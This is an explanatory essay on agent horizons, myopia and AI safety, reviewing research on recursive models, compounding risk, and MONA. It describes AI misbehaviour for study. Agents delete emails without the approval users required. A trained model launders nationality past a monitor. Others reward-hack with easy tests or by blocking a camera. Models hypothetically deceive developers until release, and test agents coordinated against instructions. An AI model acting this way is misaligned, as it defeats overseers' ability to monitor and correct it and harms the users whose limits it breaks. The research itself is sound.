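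Voting works this well only when each vote covers a small step. If each call had to write out 10,000 moves at 99.9% reliability per move, only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely right, and gathering enough matching answers would take an impractical number of calls. This may explain why Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over complete long answers improved results only marginally. Voting also reduces accuracy on steps where the model is usually wrong. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of the right answer to about 23%.

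The researchers supplied the decomposition. They defined a step as one move and included in every prompt a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. Given that strategy, the right move depends only on the current position and the last move, so no call needed to look ahead. As with the recipe card in the bakery example, people included the strategy for the result it eventually produces. According to Meyerson and colleagues, models most often suggest this same strategy when nobody provides one, but the experiment didn't test whether a model could divide up the work itself. They describe finding good decompositions automatically as an open problem.

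The experiment is strong evidence that unreliable single steps can be combined into a reliable long process. It is much weaker evidence that such steps can reach a distant goal without being given a strategy, and most projects have no ready-made strategy. Most projects also have many acceptable next steps, so votes for identical answers would rarely accumulate.

### When the model divides the work

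In a *recursive language model*, the model decides how to divide a task and calls copies of itself to handle the parts. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2026) uses this design for inputs too long for a model to read at once. The scaffold stores the whole input as a variable in a programming environment and shows the model only the input's length and a short sample. The model writes code that searches the input, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. The code stores the results in other variables, which it can combine or divide again.

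One test used questions whose answers were spread across several of 1,000 documents, which totaled 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 could read at most 272,000 tokens at a time. It answered 91.3% of the questions correctly when it ran as a recursive model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the pieces. An agent that summarized the documents as it went answered 70.5% correctly.

In another test, the input fitted easily into GPT-5's window, but the task required comparing nearly every pair of entries. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself and 58.0 as a recursive model. A version that could write code but not call further copies of the model scored 43.9, so much of the gain came from keeping the input outside the model. With Qwen3-Coder, the version without further calls did better than the full one on two of the four tests, by ten points on questions about large bodies of code and by about one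 point on questions about 1,000 documents.

Here the researchers gave the model only general instructions for working in the environment, and the model chose how to divide each task. The copies that handle the pieces can be as narrow in focus as the calls in the Hanoi experiment. But the call that writes the program has to consider the whole task and how the results will fit together, so a recursive system still needs lookahead, concentrated in a few calls.

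*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents when to delegate to new copies of themselves and what to tell them. If training rewards delegation for what the copies later achieve, the training signal covers more than the delegating call, and the agent has a reason to prepare for later calls.

Giving each copy only its own piece can also prevent it from using shortcuts learned in training. In *How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, Yang, Li and colleagues compared models that write all their reasoning into one growing text with models that start a new text for each subproblem. Both did well on problems like those in training, but the models with one growing text did much worse on longer or more deeply nested problems. Some of them had learned to copy an earlier number that happened to equal the answer throughout training,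 which is impossible in a new text because it has no earlier number to copy. Starting a new text also keeps a model from repeating its past mistakes, but it hides instructions that a later step may need.

### Small risks and forgotten limits

The formula for reliability also works for rare harms. If each step has a probability q of causing serious harm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful step in n is

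1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A 0.1% risk per step becomes a 63% risk over 1,000 steps. An evaluation that runs each step a few hundred times could easily miss a problem that most long projects would run into.

A project's total risk depends heavily on whether harm at one step is independent of harm at the others. Suppose the average risk of 0.1% per step comes entirely from a faulty setting that affects one project in a thousand and causes harm at every step. The risk to a project of 1,000 steps is then still only 0.1%, because the other 999 projects are safe throughout.

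*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) replaces independence with a weaker condition. As long as no harm has occurred yet, the next opportunity for harm must carry a risk of at least ε, whatever else has happened before. The chance of getting through each opportunity safely is then at most 1 − ε, so the total risk over n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the example of the faulty setting, the condition fails after the first step, because a project that gets through it safely has no remaining risk. A risk that halves at every opportunity doesn't meet the condition either. Starting from 0.1%, it adds up to at most 0.2%, however long the project runs.

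In this result, n is the number of opportunities for harm, not the total number of steps. An agent that reads 900 emails and deletes three has three opportunities to delete one wrongly.

Shen and colleagues also measured one source of such risk, agents' failure to keep following a limit that the user set much earlier. For example, a user asks an agent to tidy her inbox but to get her approval before deleting anything. After many unrelated exchanges, she asks it to continue tidying, and it deletes emails without asking. They built 103 scenarios like this, involving files, money, email and other tools, and ran each one five times under four conditions. The history was either short or long, and the user either did or did not repeat the limit when the task resumed.

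With a long history, GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the limit in 1.0% of runs when the user repeated the limit and in 12.4% when she did not. With a short history, it did so in 1.0% of runs whether or not she repeated the limit. In 11.5% of matched pairs, the model finished the task within the limit when the user repeated it, but finished the task and broke the limit when she did not. Across seven models, this rate ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%.

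The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of what GPT-5.5 can read, so the model usually still had the limit in its context, and losing access to the text doesn't explain these failures. Storing an instruction therefore doesn't ensure that the model will follow it at a later step. The failure rates come from scenarios designed to put a limit at stake, so applying them to every step of ordinary work would greatly overstate the risk.

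The team's remedy stores each limit in a separate library and adds it back to the prompt when a related task comes up. A fixed program then checks every proposed action and blocks any that break a rule. With both parts in place, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs and finished more tasks safely than before. The runs covered only 103 different scenarios, so a failure rate of a percent or two could have gone unnoticed. The check covers only rules that the system has recorded correctly.

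### The tiger and its teeth

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 online story, describes how a loop like the ones above could become dangerous even if no single call had a long-term aim. The model in the story is a very capable text predictor with no wants, no memory and no ability to plan beyond a few seconds' worth of thought. A user asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

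The user in the story doesn't run the program, but the author describes what might have happened if he had. Some calls detect that the process is badly coordinated and write code to improve it. They add memory, recover from crashes and spread to other computers. One well-organized branch shuts down the rest, and the resulting system is far better at pursuing paperclips than any single call.

As an argument, the story makes roughly these claims:

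1. A model with no goals of its own can propose a program that calls a model repeatedly, because such a program is a good answer to the question.
2. Somebody will run a program like this.
3. Stored text will let the process pursue an aim for much longer than one call lasts.
4. The calls will improve the process itself, including its memory and coordination.
5. The improved process will become powerful enough to do great harm, without anybody having wanted this.

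Current systems clearly support the claim that people will run such programs, since running them is now a common way to use language models. The compiler project also supports the claim about stored text, because work continued for two weeks across sessions that had no memory of one another. Recursive language models routinely write code that calls a model, but they do so because researchers told or trained them to, whereas the story's model comes up with the idea by itself. It could plausibly do so without any goal, since its training text would describe such programs, but current systems provide indirect evidence for this.

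The evidence partly supports self-improvement. Agents in *Emergence World* can write new tools, which everyone can use if the other agents approve them, and many coding agents write notes that help later sessions. In the best-documented long projects, however, people designed the loop and repaired it when the agents got stuck. The story requires a process that keeps improving its own structure without such help. The author admits that the program might crash, and the experiments on long chains give reason to expect this, because errors accumulate and sometimes cause more errors.

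The story's answer to this objection is that only one branch has to survive. If many versions run at once and the best-organized one takes over, occasional failures don't matter, just as a population can adapt even if most mutations are harmful. But selection favors whatever helps a branch persist and spread, which may have little to do with paperclips. Selection also needs enough variation, and enough computing time before somebody notices. Nobody has shown such a process growing from an ordinary request into a serious threat, so the last claim remains conjecture.

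Today's strongest models are also poor evidence for the story's main point, that the danger doesn't depend on the model having its own aims. Training on long tasks may have given them longer horizons than the text predictor in the story had. METR reported that OpenAI test agents coordinated through a shared message board in July 2026 when they were supposed to work separately, but this doesn't show that the agents were myopic.

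The author expects that forbidding the model to call itself would achieve little, because the model could suggest calling a different model, or give advice on building a factory that turned out to be dangerous in some other way. On this view, a sufficiently good answer can be dangerous whether or not an agent produced it. This seems right for answers that people carry out without understanding them. It is a less convincing reason to doubt checks on what a program may do, since the paperclip program does nothing until somebody runs it. The user in the story was safe because he read a few lines of code and decided not to run them. A person can't read everything over nearly 2,000 sessions, so most of that checking would have to be automatic.

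## Does the horizon belong to the agent or to the process?

Carlini's compiler took two weeks to build, and each session of the language model started with no memory of the previous one. The project's two-week horizon could belong to the model, the task files, the loop or Carlini himself. The same uncertainty applies to markets that price thirty-year bonds and to plants whose seeds outlast a drought. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to resolve it, and each predicts different things well.

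### Horizon as a trait of the agent

On the most familiar view, the horizon is part of an agent's preferences or planning, so an agent with a low discount factor or a shallow search is short-sighted in every setting. *Partial Agency* allows that myopia may be "just a time-preference, nothing special", but adds that a patient agent can repeatedly take money from a steeply discounting one. For example, a farmer might sell his neighbour next year's harvest for a good dinner, and do the same every year.

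This view helps predict what happens when an agent moves. The farmer will probably make the same bad bargains in the next village. The woman with her grandmother's recipe card has no such trait, so her bread gets worse in a hot country.

An agent and the process that produced it can also have different horizons. *Partial Agency* points out that a process can select without regard to an effect and still produce agents that care about it. Natural selection has no information about later generations, yet it produced people with long horizons of their own, who save for their grandchildren. A desert seed has no preferences, so its apparent foresight needs another explanation.

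### Optimization without an optimizer

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization without a separate agent. In his definition, an *optimizing system* tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way.

One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x, computes the slope of (x² − 2)² at that point, takes a small step downhill, and repeats until the slope is almost zero. At a guess of 1, the slope is −4, so a step size of 0.001 moves the guess to 1.004. If somebody overwrites the guess with 3 halfway through, the program still ends at 1.41421. But its basin is smaller than the essay suggests. From −1 the program settles at −1.41421, and from 0 it stops at once because the slope is already zero.

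A team of builders in a sealed site also qualifies, because they will replace a wall if somebody removes it overnight. A tree qualifies too, because it can grow a new trunk from its stump. Billiard balls do not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

Flint's systems differ in how many kinds of disturbance they survive, whether a tiny change could give them a new target, and how clearly they divide into an optimizing part and a part it acts on. The division is clear when a robot moves a vase. In systems like a tree, where it isn't clear, Flint thinks looking for the optimizing part makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

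This is a good description of how myopic steps can reliably reach a distant state, but it barely addresses horizons. Flint mentions time mainly to suggest that a system might need to keep its tendency only "up to time T", since everything eventually decays. T is how long the system keeps working, not how far ahead a consequence can be and still affect what the system does.

A reviewer of the essay objects that the definition also leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. If the definition doesn't require this ability, the reviewer argues, the risks from optimization would include runaway global warming and pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection.

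### Many trials or a single path

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into two kinds. In *selection*, a process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and keeps the best. Natural selection works this way, as does a program that tests thousands of settings and outputs one. In *control*, a system such as a heat-seeking missile follows a single path and can't try several and keep the best, so every decision counts.

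Selection and control often occur together. A chess program controls a real game, in which it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among thousands of simulated continuations. Evolution selects among organisms that control their own bodies. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, gives the example of someone who mentally selects among several blueprints for a house and then builds only one.

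This suggests measuring two horizons. The horizon of a selection process covers whatever happens before it compares results, such as the ten steps between rounds of population-based training, while the horizon of a controller covers whatever its present decision takes into account. A dormant desert seed has almost no horizon as a controller, but the selection that shaped it was sensitive to whole cycles of wet and dry years.

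Demski does not formally define the distinction between selection and control, and admits to some remaining confusion. One difficult case is a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. She can try any machine at any time, as in selection, but every trial costs her money, as in control. Demski also considers whether the distinction applies more to ways of analysing a system than to systems themselves. Either way, the distinction helps in understanding what happens when trials are too expensive to repeat.

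### Reasons that nobody had in mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting a system by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. He counts any system that people can predict this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (1988 abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Intentional Stance*).

On this view, it matters little whether an organism or evolution did the reasoning. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, which limits disease, but they are only reacting to a chemical on the corpse. Dennett would still explain the behavior as a way to limit disease, but he would attribute that reasoning to the evolution that shaped ants rather than to the ant. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, he accordingly lists four things to interpret: texts, people, artifacts and the design of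 organisms.

The intentional stance works well for seeds in their usual desert. Someone who asks what a seed should do if it "knew" about droughts will correctly predict that most seeds stay dormant. But von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that talk of "Mother Nature's beliefs" does nothing to explain natural selection, because she "simply does what she 'desires' to do".

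This objection is more than a matter of wording, because where the reasoning happened matters whenever information about the future arrives before experience. A gardener who is saving seed for a drought can sow all of it after reading a forecast of rain. Natural selection has no beliefs that a forecast could correct, so desert seeds stay dormant as before.

### A causal test of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing in advance which parts of a system are agents. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

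Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way on a quarter of its moves. If it heads right, it finds the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and if it heads left, only 30%. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left on most trials and gives the mouse time to learn this, it starts heading left. It also heads left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

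A further experiment tests whether the mouse values its position for itself or only as a means to the cheese. Suppose the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that labels decisions and goals. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change. Evolving populations and real markets often do not respond optimally.

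Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the test includes the process that created it. If a heater starts to cool a room instead of heating it, its thermostat will keep switching it on and make the room colder. But designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat. If an agent is a system that would adapt when its actions have different effects, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat and its design process together are. Most trained reinforcement learners are similar, because they would behave differently only after retraining. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often "derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them".

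### The same test with a delay

The mouse can adapt only if the experimenter changes the cheese on every trial and waits for its learning to settle. The criterion depends on whether the mouse adapts, not on how long it takes. To apply it to horizons, one can change only a distant consequence of an action, leaving its immediate results the same, and record what adapts and how soon. Neither this extension nor the results below come from Kenton and colleagues.

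Suppose the reward in cell 5 of the corridor becomes a penalty of 1. An agent with a fixed table of values walks into it on every pass. If the agent is still learning, with a learning rate of 1, its first pass lowers the estimate for cell 4 from 1 to −1. On the next pass, a step right from cell 3 scores −0.9 and a step left scores 0.729, so the agent turns back. An agent that knew the layout and was told about the penalty could recompute its whole table before taking a step. The learning agent and the recomputing agent would both choose greedily and differ only in how they fill in the table.

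Suppose dry years stop for the desert plants. A type whose seeds always germinate now multiplies by four every year, while a type that germinates a third of its seeds only doubles. If the first type starts as one seed in a million, it catches up after about 20 years. The population does not start to respond until the first drought fails to come.

A bond's price falls as soon as traders believe the borrower will repay less. The equivalent of the further experiment with the mouse is a government promise to buy the bond next year at a price set today. A trader who plans to sell next year then has no reason to care about the repayment in year thirty. Before the promise, she responded to that repayment only because it affected the resale price, so her own preferences extend one year ahead even though her bids reflected events in year thirty.

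If defection stopped lowering the next reward, cooperative learners under population-based training would lose the advantage that led the outer loop to copy them, and their own updates would turn them into defectors. Krueger and colleagues ran a similar test when they swapped environments, so that the later benefit of cooperating went to a different learner, and cooperation nearly disappeared. The reverse change might have no effect, because if every learner is already a firm defector when defection starts to lower the next reward, the outer loop has no cooperative learner to copy.

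*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) gives a suitable example of a scaffolded model. A language model explores a company's database by changing a field, such as the quantity on an order, and looking for changes it didn't make, such as a new total. It writes each regularity down as a rule, which it can later refine or delete. The language model never changes, so everything the agent learns is in the stored rules. After exploring, it answers questions from the finished rules and can no longer experiment. If editing an order began to alter a record in another table, the agent could adapt while it was still exploring but not afterwards.

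| Case | Distant consequence that changes | What adapts | Persistent state | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor agent | The reward in cell 5 becomes a penalty | The choice in cell 3 | Table of values | After one pass, or never if the table is fixed |
| Desert seeds | Dry years stop | The share of seeds that germinate | Genes and dormant seeds | About 20 years if the better type starts at one in a million |
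| Bond market | The repayment in year 30 falls | The price | The bond and its market price | Once traders believe the news |
| Learners under population-based training | Defection stops lowering the next reward | The share of cooperative learners | Network weights | Probably several rounds of selection |
| Scaffolded model | Editing an order begins to alter another record | The rules that later calls follow | Stored text | Once a call records the change and another reads it |

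Every case passes the test if the process includes the table, the genes, the prices, the outer loop or the stored rules. If it excludes them, the seeds, the learners, the language model and the corridor agent fail. The trader is harder to classify because she can respond to news about year thirty, but only while other people's bids make next year's price depend on that news.

### Do all lasting effects count?

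Someone might object that this reasoning gives a horizon to anything with long-lasting effects. *Defining optimization* discusses a similar difficulty, that one could claim a system was optimizing for whatever outcome it produced.

The test with a delay excludes most such cases because it requires the early steps to change. The squirrel would still bury the acorn if the oak that grows from it, once forgotten, were going to die after a year instead of two centuries. A ball rolling into a valley also fails the test, because digging the valley floor deeper a kilometre ahead doesn't change how the ball starts rolling if the slope under it stays the same. By Flint's definition, the ball and valley are a weak optimizing system, so a system can reliably reach a distant target without having a long horizon.

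This reply is weaker for anything with a long evolutionary history. If buried acorns never grew, oak woods would shrink over the centuries and squirrels might evolve different habits. Squirrels as a population could therefore pass the test, although the response would be faint and take thousands of years. Such a horizon is very different from a bond market's, so a simple yes or no leaves out too much. It helps to report the size and speed of the response as well, but for most species nobody can measure either.

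### Where the process ends

What counts as part of the process can also seem arbitrary. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that the usual theories of rational choice draw a sharp line between an agent and its surroundings. Without such a line, somebody can keep widening the process's boundary until it includes a person who planned ahead, and then credit the whole process with her foresight.

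Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on what a model of the situation includes. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct readings or doesn't. If the model includes all three, the blueprint counts as the decision and correct readings as the goal. The thermometer counts as the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, or as the goal if it leaves out the readings instead.

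The choice of boundary can affect safety. In many reinforcement learning systems, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor relies only on the critic's predictions, and the critic is trained only to predict accurately. An analyst who treated the critic as the sole agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its rewards, which Kenton and colleagues consider plainly wrong. The actor and critic together do try to influence them. The corridor agent is similarly divided, since its greedy rule uses the table to choose actions and the table is updated from the rewards.

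They find the same problem in a proposal for safer recommenders. The proposal was to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, which was meant to leave it nothing to gain by changing the real user's opinions. But designers commonly build such a model from past clicks. If people had reacted differently to earlier recommendations, the model would be different and the recommender would learn to recommend different things. If the model is built this way, the process as a whole responds to how it influences people, even though the recommender is never rewarded for a real click.

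The best reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that although people choose the boundary, they don't choose whether the parts inside it adapt, which an experiment can in principle test. Researchers can also test which parts the adaptation depends on by removing them one at a time. Without the recipe card, for example, the bread no longer benefits from earlier bakers' experience.

Removing parts can still mislead an investigator about which ones steer. A part can be necessary without steering. Flint discusses a person who is working to make money and would fail without a liver, although the plan isn't in the liver. Removal can also miss a part that does steer, if another part can take its place. If both an automatic test and a human reviewer would catch the same fault in a program, removing either one changes nothing, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that neither matters. She would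 have to remove parts in combination, and a large system has far too many combinations to try.

### Before the first failure

The most serious objection is that a process that adapts only after many failures doesn't look ahead at all. One town might raise its levee a little after every flood, while another hires an engineer who studies the river and builds a levee before the first flood. After a century, the two levees may be equally high, and the delay test would show that both towns respond to floods, but only the second town was safe from the start.

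The first town's levee is, admittedly, now in place before each new flood. Desert seeds also stay dormant before a drought, because earlier seeds that germinated in dry years died. When the same kind of event keeps recurring, the results of past failures can serve the same purpose as a forecast, and an observer may be unable to tell the difference. But past failures can prepare a town or a species only for kinds of events that have already happened.

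*Foresight* changes an action before a consequence has occurred even once, whereas *adaptation by repetition* needs earlier occurrences. Timing helps to tell them apart. If an action's result takes thirty years to arrive and behavior changes within a day, the change can't come from experience of that result. A bond market can respond this far ahead of a result when traders have good information, but the seeds and the learners under population-based training can't.

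Adaptation by repetition is also slow when consequences are distant. If a building material takes ten years to fail, and builders abandon it only after five failures, a town that tries one building at a time needs fifty years, while five towns that try it at the same time need only ten. Parallel trials speed up natural selection in the same way, but only if some carriers survive, so they don't help against a frost that kills the whole population at once.

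Demski describes the extreme case, in which options become so hard to evaluate that a process can no longer filter them by trying them out. It has to produce a single option and try to make it a good one, so it shifts from selection to control. This happens when an event can occur only once or when nobody would survive it.

Foresight usually relies on trials too, but these take place in a model of the world. The engineer can simulate a thousand floods of her town, and a chess program can simulate thousands of losing games before it makes a move. As Demski notes, such a search is only as good as its model. If the engineer underestimates how much snow melts into the river, all thousand simulated floods will be too small.

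Repetition can produce a system that has foresight. Human brains evolved over many generations, and people now use them to plan for events that none of their ancestors faced. Training a language model is also repetitive, but a model trained on accounts of hundreds of failed software projects may warn a team about a problem before it first occurs in their project. How useful the warning is depends largely on how closely the new project resembles the old ones.

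## Short-sightedness as a safety property of AI systems

A model that can foresee problems and warn people about them could also use that foresight to plan against people. Some AI safety researchers therefore hope to build systems that can reason about the future but give it no weight when choosing actions.

### The case for myopia

Suppose a model in training has picked up an aim that its developers would reject. If it acts on that aim now, they will probably notice and train it away. If the aim extends to later results, the model has a reason to behave well until its release and pursue the aim afterwards. This kind of deception gives up something now to get more later, and so does gathering money, computing power or influence for future use. An agent that never makes such trades has no reason to deceive its developers in this way or to gather resources for later.

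*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a model that learns to imitate a person. If its objective included later episodes, it might give her an unusually simple plan now so that she would be easier to imitate while carrying it out. A myopic imitator would gain nothing from doing this. But myopia doesn't prevent mistakes. A model that infers from someone buying paperclips that people want as many as possible could do great harm while trying to imitate a person.

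Making the horizon only somewhat shorter may not help. An agent with good aims gets worse as its horizon shrinks from decades to months, because it will use up resources that people need later. An agent with bad aims and a horizon of one day can still do a lot of damage if it is capable enough. Most proposals therefore use an extremely short horizon, where the agent gives weight only to its present action or a brief episode.

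### Why a myopic agent might not press the button

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. Not pressing it represents deception, because both give up reward now for the sake of later reward. The goal is therefore an agent that reliably presses the button, but the paper describes several ways in which an agent that cares only about the present episode might still not press it.

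The agent in each episode is nearly the same program as the one before it. If it knows this, it may treat its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose. Let c be the probability that the two choose alike. An agent that presses expects 1 − 10c, and an agent that refrains expects −10(1 − c), so refraining looks better whenever c is above 0.55. If the two always choose alike, an agent that presses gets −9 and one that refrains gets 0. The agent refrains because doing so is evidence that its predecessor also refrained, not as a sacrifice for its successor.

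This reasoning is called *superrationality*. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice, so an agent that follows it rejects this reasoning. The agent's predecessor has already pressed or refrained, so pressing adds 1 in either case. The post suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory" whose agents would always betray their own copies, never doubt where they are in time, and never turn themselves into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory meets the first requirement but not the last. Superrational agents often earn more, so a causal agent might rewrite itself to become one. A completely myopic agent would have less reason to do this, since the benefits of a rewrite mostly come later. One commenter was uneasy about relying on AI systems to stay dumb in some ways as they become more capable than people in others.

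Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing still gives a reward of 1 but reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that assigns probability p to being past that step expects a reward of 1 − 10p from pressing, so it doesn't press if p is above 10%.

Such uncertainty can make selfish agents cooperate. Suppose two myopic players each earn 1 if both cooperate and lose 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer earns 2 and the other loses 1. Now add a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions before assigning payoffs. When only one betrays, each expects the average of 2 and −1, which is 0.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, since it earns 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of −1 against a betrayer. Similarly, an AI that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use might act deceptively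 because it could gain more in one case than it would lose in the other.

In a stranger example, an agent chooses between two buttons. STOP ends the task and gives the agent a reward of 1, while DEFERENCE reduces its reward by 1 and gives 10 to the agent of the previous episode. The agent might suspect that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and press DEFERENCE to improve its chances, even though STOP gives it more reward. A deployed model that reasoned this way might serve the aims of earlier versions of itself.

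A myopic agent may also have the wrong goal. An agent whose only goal is "do not press the button" can pursue it myopically and never press the button. Any sequence of actions perfectly fulfils some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that one dangerous goal, doing well in training for its own sake, is unlikely to arise because it is more complicated than most goals that developers train for.

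Training could also push a myopic model towards a longer horizon. Suppose a model is trained to give helpful answers but learns to aim for short ones. If it is myopic, its answers are too short and it loses reward. If it also aimed to give short answers after training, it might give full answers now to keep training from changing that aim, and it would get more reward. Training could therefore favor the far-sighted version, although correcting the aim would also increase reward.

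### Can researchers specify safe myopic reasoning?

Evan Hubinger, who wrote about these problems with Mark Xu, thought they could be solved. His post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) outlines how developers might make powerful AI safe with current machine learning methods. It defines a myopic agent as one whose objective concerns only its own next action, not that action's effects on the world.

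His main example is a model that tries to answer as HCH would. HCH is an imagined process in which a person answers a question with help from copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. To predict HCH's answer about a ten-year project, the model may have to think ten years ahead. But the model chooses its answer to match HCH's, so it has no reason to deceive anyone or acquire more computers.

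As evidence that such an agent is possible, Hubinger cited LCDT, a decision theory in which an agent assumes its action cannot influence other agents. He then proposed building tools to check that a model reasons myopically and using them early in training, before the model can deceive anyone. He also proposed choosing later training steps that preserve this property, so that the final model has it too. He expected building the tools to be the hardest part.

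Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the first step, specifying the safe kind of agent, was already the hard part. He argued that designing a machine whose effects must unfold correctly over hours and days requires far-sighted work, however the system that designs it is built. He agreed when another commenter described his position as a kind of conservation law, under which a plan that reliably achieves distant results must come from reasoning about distant results. John Wentworth added that if a myopic model solves such a problem by imitating HCH, the far-sighted reasoning happens in HCH, which is then either dangerous or not capable enough.

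Hubinger accepted that something has to reason about the distant future, and that HCH is probably not capable enough. He claimed that a model can do this reasoning without adopting the distant result as its own goal. Developers would need to choose a process that doesn't deceive people, and they would have the model imitate it only because running the process directly would be far too slow.

This answers the charge that myopic imitation is contradictory, but two practical difficulties remain. Richard Ngo asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't simply acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to reason about them anyway. Hubinger agreed that ordinary training on imitation would probably produce the wrong goal, which is why his plan depends on the checking tools. Joe Collman doubted that an LCDT agent could do useful work. To imitate HCH, the agent has to simulate people while assuming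 that nothing it changes in the simulation affects what they do, so its predictions about them could be badly wrong.

### MONA, step by step

Farquhar and colleagues change only what training rewards, so they don't have to specify how a model should reason. They target *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A multi-step hack requires at least two actions that earn the reward only in combination, such as covering a sensor and later exploiting the blocked sensor.

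The usual remedy for bad behavior is to change the reward, but this fails if nobody can recognize the behavior as bad. A monitor may make matters worse if training uses its outputs as rewards. Suppose an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary reinforcement learning might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

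MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The environment gives any reward that the action earns immediately.
3. An overseer judges how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out, and gives an approval reward.
4. Training adjusts the agent using only the sum of these two rewards. Nothing earned at later steps counts in the action's favor.

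In the notation for step rules, the score is

s(x, a) = r_I(x, a) + r_A(x, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. The agent can still learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer thinks that step is promising. In the ransomware case, it has no reason to learn to compress the code unless compression looks useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what the agent has an incentive to influence, using a diagram in which arrows run from each part of the situation to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to the final reward. Under MONA, they stop at the present state and its two rewards. The agent therefore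 has no incentive to prepare future hacks, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and received a reward based on the share of those tests the code passed. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but it was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. For a problem about counting items in a list, for example, a model might test only the empty list and then write code that always returns zero.

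Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests like this. The model earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. A model trained with MONA on the same ratings earned less reward but wrote code that did better on the held-back tests. The researchers ran each training method ten times. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement, so this was not a realistic way to train a coding assistant.

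In 2025, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA didn't also produce easy tests, since easy tests are still correct. Lindner thought the rating model probably scored thorough tests higher even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, but the researchers hadn't run the experiment with a rating of correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for writing easy tests, but something else had to lead the model to write good ones, either the rating or the way the model already wrote tests.

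The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. Seeing only the rewritten text, the model then accepted or rejected the application. The researchers had biased the data so that the decision marked as correct matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the sign of her cash flow only 70% of the time.

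With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions became more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application, the model's accuracy fell sharply. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for one nationality than for the other. For example, its summary presented the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as healthy, but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English teacher had left. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method five times.

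Filan asked why the second step didn't learn to use accidental clues in the summaries, since doing so would have earned reward immediately. Lindner suspected that it might with stronger training, because a single bit of information can leak by chance. The clean result may therefore be partly due to the limited training as well as to MONA.

The third experiment tested longer sequences in a simple grid world. The agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step that didn't do so. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. Agents with a long enough optimization horizon did this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

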